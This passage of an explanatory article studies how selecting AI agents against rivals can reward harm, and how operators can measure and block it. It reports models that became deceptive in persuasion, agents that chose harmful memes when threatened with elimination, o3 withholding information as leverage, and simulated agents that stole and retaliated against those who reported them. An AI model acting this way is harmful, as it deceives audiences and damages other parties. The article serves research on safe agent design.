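| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

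Most messages showed none of these problems even after training, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more often. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated customers.

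Here selection did change the models' behaviour, which makes this stronger evidence than a test that only observes what agents do. But the selection was for persuasion, and the deception harmed the audience. The competing versions promoted the same product or candidate, so no other seller or politician lost anything when one version won. A version also could not gain by giving up votes to its only competitor.

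The disparagement in the election messages also wasn't aimed at the rival. In one example, the trained model began to attack the "radical progressive left", but the competing message promoted the same candidate as the model's own message. The targets of the attack were outside the comparison, so the overlap, s, was zero. In a real election, where a competing agent writes the opposing candidate's messages, the same attack could affect a rival.

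### A tournament of memes

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten agents running on different models compete for karma, a score based on upvotes and downvotes. In each round they read about the same real event, then choose a meme and a forum to post it in. Some of the memes are harmful, for example because they mock a protected group or present false claims about a public figure as fact.

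Agents that chose harmful memes less often tended to finish higher. The top three chose them in 22 to 23 percent of rounds, and the bottom two in 88 and 92 percent. Sakib and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between avoiding harmful memes and earning karma, but the final standings give a correlation of about 0.88.

The scoring rules explain much of this result. In the best-matched forum, an ordinary funny meme earns six times its base value. A harmful one earns the same multiple if it stays up, but it has a 30 percent chance of removal, which brings a penalty of four times its base value. Its expected score is therefore

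0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3

times its base value. Harmful memes have slightly higher base values on average, but the best one was still worth less than the best funny one in all 98 events tested. With weaker moderation this could reverse, since harmful memes become competitive when the chance of removal is below about 9 percent. The tournament therefore does not show that feeds in general reward restraint.

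Agents lower their rivals' karma through a penalty for crowding. If two or more agents post to the same forum, each gets 70 percent of its usual karma, and if they post the same meme, each gets 85 percent. An agent subject to both penalties gets 59.5 percent. Harmful memes hurt their targets and some readers, but they do not lower another agent's karma.

An agent could use this penalty for spite. Suppose A would earn 1,000 karma in any of several forums and expects B to earn 5,000 in one of them. If A posts in B's forum, A loses 300 and B loses 1,500. B's loss averages only 167 across A's nine rivals, so A falls behind the average rival. In a pool of five agents, the average would be 375 and A would come out ahead. If a third agent was already in the forum, A's arrival would not reduce B's karma further, because the penalty is the same however many agents share a forum. A would also have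 to guess which forum B would choose, because the agents choose at the same time.

An agent can become more willing to harm the audience even when it has no channel to its rivals. When Sakib and colleagues tested models alone, a rule that eliminated agents whose karma fell too low raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent, even when the rule was calmly worded. Asking the models to maximise karma did not raise it. The models were responding to a threat in their instructions, and nobody had selected them for that response.

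### The model, the agent and the client

Sellers compete for customers, the agents that write their listings compete for clients, and the models behind those agents compete with other models. An act that harms a rival seller may therefore have no effect on rival agents or models.

Smith competed with other artists for royalties, but the software that generated his songs received none. Its makers would benefit from his fraud only if it led him or others to buy more of their service. The software would then be selected on absolute performance, and the artists who lost money were not its rivals.

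With product listings, the effect on competitors depends on which sellers use which model. Suppose six of ten sellers use agents built on model X and four use agents built on model Y. If one of the X agents wins nine customers for its client by taking one from each of the other sellers, five come from sellers who also use X and four from sellers who use Y.

| What the selector compares | Gain on the harmful agent's side | Loss on the other side |
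|---|---|---|
| Individual sellers | 9 for its client | 1 for each other seller |
| Average result of each model's clients | 0.67 for X | 1 for Y |
| Average result when every seller uses X | 0 | No other model to compare |

The more sellers use model X, the less X gains overall when one of its clients takes customers from other sellers. A developer that judges X by the combined sales of all its clients would eventually see no benefit from this. Each seller still has a reason to choose an agent that takes customers from competitors. If every seller uses the same tricks, the gains largely cancel out, as in the work by Puerto and colleagues, but a seller that stops will probably lose customers.

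An agent may be less careful when advising a client than when acting for itself. Sakib and colleagues gave three models the same 33 events and asked them to advise a client on which meme to post. Gemini 3 Flash recommended harmful memes for 16 events, compared with 9 when it was playing for itself. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B each recommended one more than when playing for themselves, which could easily be chance. Harmful memes earned less karma in this game, so a client who compared advisers by karma would have had reason to drop those that recommended them most often.

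## Measuring a channel and closing it

Comparing what an agent earns alone with what it earns alongside competitors, as in the vending-machine tests, cannot show which competitor caused a loss. An experimenter can measure one agent's effect on each of the others by running the same shared setting twice and changing only that agent.

### Replacing one agent

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated market where eight AI agents each run a company for 500 days. The companies start with equal cash and stock and sell the same three products to the same customers, who may also buy nothing. Each week, an agent can change its prices, its stock orders and its budgets for marketing, development and service. It sees its rivals' prices but not their accounts. Its score is the company's final cash plus the resale value of unsold stock, minus the company's starting value.

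Yan and colleagues run the market with all eight agents, then rerun it with a fixed operating policy, called Rule, in agent B's company. The other seven agents keep their companies and the random economic conditions stay the same, but the agents are free to act differently. The effect of B on a rival A is

A's score with B in the market − A's score with Rule in B's place

B's own difference is its score minus the score that Rule gets in the same company. The researchers replaced each of the eight agents in turn under three seeds (numbers that fix the random conditions), for a total of 27 runs. The table gives the averages in thousands of dollars. Its fourth column subtracts the effect on the average rival from the agent's own difference, a calculation that Yan and colleagues do not make.

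| Agent | Own difference from Rule | Average effect on each rival | Gain on the average rival | Difference for all eight companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +131.55 | −31.60 | +163.15 | −89.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +116.36 | +50.05 | +66.31 | +466.68 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23.28 | +19.09 | +4.19 | +156.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +13.62 | −13.97 | +27.59 | −84.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53.09 | +15.55 | −68.64 | +55.78 |
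| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −54.96 | −74.04 | +19.08 | −573.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327.00 | −18.72 | −308.28 | −458.05 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460.22 | −25.67 | −434.55 | −639.88 |

Sol and Astra both did much better than Rule, but rivals did worse with Sol in the market than with Rule, and better with Astra. Both agents won more customer orders than Rule did. With Astra in the market, the rivals together took in $437,000 less than with Rule, but they also spent $793,000 less. With Sol, they took in $1,066,000 less but spent only $882,000 less. Most companies in this market lose money, so an agent that leads its rivals to spend less can improve their results even if it takes some of their sales. Yan and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, because they did not test the rivals' spending separately.

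### A loss that gains ground

DeepSeek V4 Pro did $54,960 worse than Rule, but its rivals each did $74,040 worse, so it gained $19,080 relative to the average rival. This meets the condition for costly harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost almost the same amount, but its rivals gained, so it fell behind them. Selecting only for gains relative to rivals would favor DeepSeek V4 Pro over Gemini, although DeepSeek V4 Pro left the eight companies $573,250 worse off than Rule did and Gemini left them $55,780 better off.

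Although DeepSeek V4 Pro gained ground, its average score was a loss of $159,330, and it ranked seventh of the nine policies, while Rule ranked fourth. An operator who kept the companies with the highest scores would still have dropped DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These figures don't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro meant to hurt anyone. Its only instructed goal was to maximise its own final score. In one run it raised its development and marketing budgets to a total of $138,450 a day and went bankrupt on day 38, which looks like a mistake. Some of the harm may have passed through its prices, because Doubao Seed 1.8 copied them under all three seeds and sometimes discounted further.

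Whether the harm counts as costly to the agent also depends on which policy replaces it in the comparison. For one seed, Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second stand-in that never changed the company's initial settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro did $105,760 worse than Rule but $38,880 better than this passive stand-in. Its rivals lost about $89,000 each in both comparisons. The same conduct therefore looks like spite when the agent is compared with Rule, but like by-product harm when the baseline is the passive stand-in. To determine which it was, an investigator would have to compare the agent's earnings with what it could have earned by acting less harmfully.

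Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, found a similar dependence in teams of agents that work together. When they removed agents from teams with a coordinator, a few roles accounted for most of the effect on the team's success. When they kept every role and swapped the model behind it, the effects were spread more evenly across roles. To avoid rerunning the tasks, they also had an AI judge estimate what would have happened without a given agent. On one set of planning tasks, the judge's estimates did not match real reruns in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the team failed.

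The results of *CEO Arena* are also very noisy. Compared with Rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro lowered its rivals' combined score by $1,018,000 under one seed, $113,000 under another and $424,000 under the third. Two repeats of the first seed, with identical economic conditions, gave reductions of $455,000 and $399,000. The average over these five runs was larger than the standard deviation for only four of the 56 effects of one agent on another. Yan and colleagues used this criterion, which is not a test of statistical significance, to choose which effects to display.

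One of the four is DeepSeek V4 Pro's harm to Doubao, and even this result needs careful interpretation. Under the first seed, Doubao scored $151,000 less with DeepSeek V4 Pro in the market than with Rule. Nearly all of the difference came from unsold stock. With Rule in the market, Doubao went bankrupt on day 110 with a warehouse full of goods that still counted towards its score. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it lasted almost three times as long, until day 304, yet the formula counts DeepSeek V4 Pro's effect as harmful.

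Replacing an agent measures the effect of everything it does, not the reach, h, of a single act. To measure h, an experimenter would keep the agent and change the act. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which the experimenter makes an agent depart from its usual behaviour in copies of a market that share the same random seeds, then examines how the other agents respond.

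### When a trial counts harm as success

In statistics, interference occurs when treating one subject in an experiment changes the results of another. Interference can make a harmful agent look better than it is. Suppose an operator tries a new sales agent in 50 of its 100 shops, and each new agent takes 10 customers from a shop that still uses the old one. In the trial, shops with the new agent average 20 more customers than the others. If the operator then installs the new agent everywhere, no shop gains customers.

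Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this bias on Airbnb. The company raised the guest fee for some listings and lowered it for others to see how fees affect bookings. Guests who avoid a listing with a high fee may book one with a low fee instead, and the comparison then counts that booking twice, as a loss for the high-fee listings and a gain for the low-fee ones.

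The researchers therefore grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search. In a quarter of the groups, they assigned fees listing by listing, and in the rest they gave every listing in a group the same treatment. They estimate that interference accounted for 32.6 percent of the effect measured listing by listing. Chance has more influence on the result when treatment is assigned by group, because there are fewer groups than listings. In a second experiment, on suggested prices, the researchers could not tell whether the two methods gave different results.

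An operator could switch whole towns to a new agent, as Muir selected whole cages of hens. Customers who moved from one shop to another in the same town would then not change the town's total.

A test can also record harm to others directly. For *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built more than 80 game scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error. Most scenarios place the agents under test (the focal population) among agents trained beforehand (the background population). The main score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. They suggest also checking whether the background agents do worse once the focal agents arrive, since this may hint at how the focal agents would affect people.

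*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps that second measure, an average over the background population. It explains that everyone's combined reward cannot be the main measure because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. The background average does not show which agents lost, whereas *CEO Arena* reports the effect on each rival.

Some Melting Pot scenarios instead use copies of one agent for every player. This would expose the sales agent in the invented trial, because its copies would gain nothing by taking customers from each other.

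### Four ways to make harm unprofitable

An agent that lowers its own payoff to harm rivals improves its relative position when the average rival loses more than it does. An operator can change this by limiting the agent's ability to affect rivals, reducing the overlap between those it can harm and those it is compared with, enlarging the comparison pool, or dropping the comparison. The table applies each change to an act that lowers the actor's payoff by 2 and that of one rival in a pool of five by 10.

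| What the operator changes | Actor's loss | Average rival's loss | Does selection favour the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Protection cuts the victim's loss from 10 to 6 | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| Agents never meet their rivals | 2 | 0 | No |
| The pool grows from five to ten | 2 | 1.1 | No |
| A fixed pass mark replaces the ranking | 2 | 2.5, which no longer matters | No |

Imperfect protection is enough here if it keeps the victim's loss below 8. By-product harm is harder to discourage because the actor profits from it directly, and only protection, of these four changes, addresses it.

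### Limiting what reaches a rival

A fixed quota on a shared queue limits how much capacity one agent's requests can take from other agents. Similarly, paying each subscriber's fee only to the artists that subscriber plays limits how much money fake listeners can divert from other artists. Separate machines and narrow permissions limit how much one agent can interfere with another's work.

Narrow permissions are hard to maintain, however. Kanchi points out that companies grant permissions by role and seldom revise them, while the division of work among agents may change every hour. An operator can instead check each action against the current assignments. In Kanchi's tests, this stopped all direct interference but did not stop agents from filing false reports about their own incidents. Kanchi also warns that whoever writes the list of actions shown to an agent can provoke interference by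 adding a neighbour's jobs to it. The logs will then record the harm as the agent's.

A check protects rivals only if they can trust whoever runs it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (*Guardrails Between Agents*, 2026) rebuilt a simulated town in which AI agents can steal, punch and set fire to buildings. A rule that refused such acts before they took effect blocked 341 attempted crimes over 18 runs and let none through. The agents kept trying, so the rule took away their ability to commit crimes but not their inclination to.

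The researchers then divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the town. When the host cheated, it allowed 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When every organisation could verify a shared, signed record of all actions, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping system, every agent ran on a Grok model, and no agent could attack the record. Still, a marketplace owner that also sells through its own agents is in the same position as the host.

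Some rules let agents hurt each other at no loss to themselves, as when a losing bidder raises the winner's price in a second-price auction. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) defines a stricter standard for auctions. Honest bidding must give each bidder its highest payoff, and no other bid may give it the same payoff while making another bidder worse off. Under this standard, a bidder can't depart from honest bidding to harm another without lowering its own payoff, but one willing to accept that loss could still do damage.

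Isolation also prevents agents from helping each other. Anthropic compared two ways of using its model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one, agents worked separately, each searching an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents chose where to look, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings.

| | Separate agents | Cooperating group |
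|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Where they searched | Core code only | Anywhere in the projects |

The group found nearly thirteen times as many flaws as the separate agents, using about four times as much text. But roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, Anthropic found that the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage may come from the freedom to search anywhere, which an operator could also give to separate agents. Both methods found the same 12 flaws, but each also found many that the other missed. The agents in the group also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

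Each agent in the group had its own virtual machine, so the forum let them help each other without exposing their files and programs. If Anthropic had kept only the agents with the most accepted findings, the forum would have become a channel for harm, because a reviewer could have gained by rejecting a rival's work. A separate, non-competing agent made the final decisions and could have limited that damage.

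### Playing one group and ranking another

An operator who needs agents to interact can still avoid matching them with their rivals. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld considers tournaments in which every program plays every other and the organiser rewards the highest-ranked. Suppose a program occasionally gets the chance to secretly deduct 100 points from its opponent without losing any itself. Doing so earns the program no points but may push the opponent below it in the ranking, so a program built to win should always take the chance, and should even give up a few of its own points to do so.

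Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into groups A and B. Programs in A play only against programs in B, and the organiser ranks each group separately. The overlap, s, is then zero, so a program gains nothing in its ranking from an opponent's loss. Some conferences apply the same idea to peer review by not sending researchers papers that compete with their own.

The split makes the results less precise. With 40 entrants, each program meets 20 opponents instead of 39. If the results against different opponents are independent, the uncertainty in its average score rises by about 40 percent. The loss of precision matters most in small tournaments, where the incentive to harm opponents is also strongest.

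Outsiders can also undo the split. If the organiser publishes the programs, anyone can run the full tournament and announce an overall winner. If only the scores are public, readers can still compare them across the two groups. Entrants who want to do well in these unofficial comparisons again have a reason to harm their opponents. The organiser could publish the order without the scores, but readers would not know whether second place was close, and entrants might take bigger risks to come first.

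The split works only if the damage ends with the match. If a seller in group A bankrupts a supplier in group B that the other sellers in A need, it soon harms its rivals, even though the supplier is not one of them. To prevent this, the organiser would have to restore every opponent to its original state before that opponent's next match.

In a single market with many sellers, the organiser can put each candidate in its own copy, with the same outside agents as competitors. Eight candidates would then need eight runs instead of one. A candidate could still profit by taking customers from those outside agents, so this arrangement blocks spite but not by-product harm.

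### Scoring each agent by itself

Macé and colleagues recommend absolute scoring, which needs no division into groups. With a fixed pass mark, an agent above the mark gains nothing by lowering another's score, and an agent below it that sacrifices some of its own score to do so falls further behind. In Kanchi's build system, agents also interfered far less when their reward was their own score.

A pass mark is hard to keep when places are scarce. If a company needs one agent and ten pass, choosing the highest scorer means judging the agents against each other again. The company could draw lots among those that passed, but it would often miss the best agent. Raising the mark each year to match the average agent also brings back the comparison, though more slowly. In a zero-sum game, an agent's own score already includes its opponent's losses.

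Absolute scoring also lets agents profit at others' expense. Sol had the second-highest average score in *CEO Arena*, behind Astra, although the market as a whole did worse with Sol than with Rule. An operator could instead select agents by the combined difference for all eight companies, which would keep Astra first but drop Sol to fifth. This method requires a replacement run for every agent. It also penalises ordinary competition, because an agent that wins customers with a better product lowers its rivals' sales, and the scores don't count the customers' gains.

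Agents sometimes withhold help even when nobody compares them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave each of ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the other copies. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 still achieved only 17 percent of what full cooperation would have produced. It wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39 percent of its private notes, while the best-performing models never did.

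Hiding public messages and other agents' revenues raised o3's output by 22 percent and GPT-5-mini's by 49 percent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 percent. Yadav and colleagues think Sonnet 4 used the public information to coordinate. The change also removed the agents' memory of their own earlier notes, so the revenues may not explain all of the effect. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Besides removing rewards for harm, an operator can therefore add a small bonus for helping, which may change an agent's behaviour a great deal.

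Changing the scoring rule will not remove a hostile motive that a model already has. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes a simple way to test for one. A model chooses among four ways to allocate points to itself and another model. In some versions, the option with the widest gap between the two models also gives the fewest points. A model that picks this option when no ranking is at stake gives up points to widen the gap.

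### Larger pools

A larger comparison pool spreads the victim's loss over more rivals. DeepSeek V4 Pro lowered the combined score of its seven rivals by $518,290. If an operator had also compared it with companies in other markets, which it could not affect, its gain relative to the average rival would have disappeared in a pool of eleven.

Adding agents to the same market might not have done this, because the new agents could have suffered too. A larger pool also gives little protection when only the winner survives. Oesterheld notes that if only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place, each gains whatever the other loses, no matter how many others take part.

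Enlarging the pool is unlikely to make agents less competitive right away. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models competed to win debates, and raising the number of debaters from four to ten did not significantly change how competitively they behaved. A larger pool changes which behaviour selection favours, and any effect on the agents would appear only after many rounds of selection.

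### Does closing a channel remove a useful deterrent?

An agent that can hurt others can also punish those that cheat it. Suppose A can gain 5 by an act that takes 10 from B, and B can retaliate, giving up 2 to take 8 from A. If A expects retaliation, it expects a net loss of 3 and leaves B alone. An operator who blocks only the retaliation makes A's act profitable. If the operator blocks both acts, B has nothing left to deter. Closing only part of a channel is therefore dangerous, for example when a check stops an agent from striking back at a neighbour but doesn't stop the false report that provoked it.

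Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour in some cases, and say better tests are needed to distinguish such punishment from spite. They also consider whether an AI system that others see as less spiteful would get worse deals. They expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful the system is, or may have already settled on their own strategy.

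*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports a simulation in which ten agents shared a resource that grew back slowly. When the experimenters switched punishment off at step 15, cooperation collapsed and the agents used up the resource faster. But these agents followed fixed rules that made them respond to punishment.

Language models respond to punishment less reliably than people do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players could contribute to a common pot and then pay to punish each other. Punishment raises people's last-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but it slightly lowered the models'. The models also punished the wrong players, and being punished hardly changed how likely a model was to punish others in the next round.

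Other experiments have had better results with some models. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) summarises work by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues on groups that could adopt costly sanctions. Conventional language models contributed 69 to 94 percent of the maximum, while models trained to reason at length contributed 27 to 63 percent and often produced explicit arguments for letting others contribute instead.

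Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tried punishing crimes in their town instead of blocking them. Proof from the shared record made accusations more likely to succeed, and there were fewer crimes in four of five pairs of runs. But one agent, whose instructions encouraged crime, committed at least 86 percent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time. Some offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them, so allowing accusations created a new reason for harm. With current models, an operator that gives up blocking to preserve deterrence may lose more than it gains.

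The effect of removing a deterrent also depends on what it protects. Sellers in a price cartel can use the threat of a price war to keep each other from cutting prices, and customers would benefit if that threat disappeared. Steady high prices do not prove that such a threat exists. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* reports that the same market outcome can come from agents that punish price cuts or from agents that just avoid making them, so it forces a departure from the high price and measures the response.

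In a split tournament, a program in group A can still punish an opponent in group B for breaking an agreement, and it benefits if the opponent then cooperates in later rounds of the match. But it no longer gains in the ranking by harming an opponent whose behaviour will not change.
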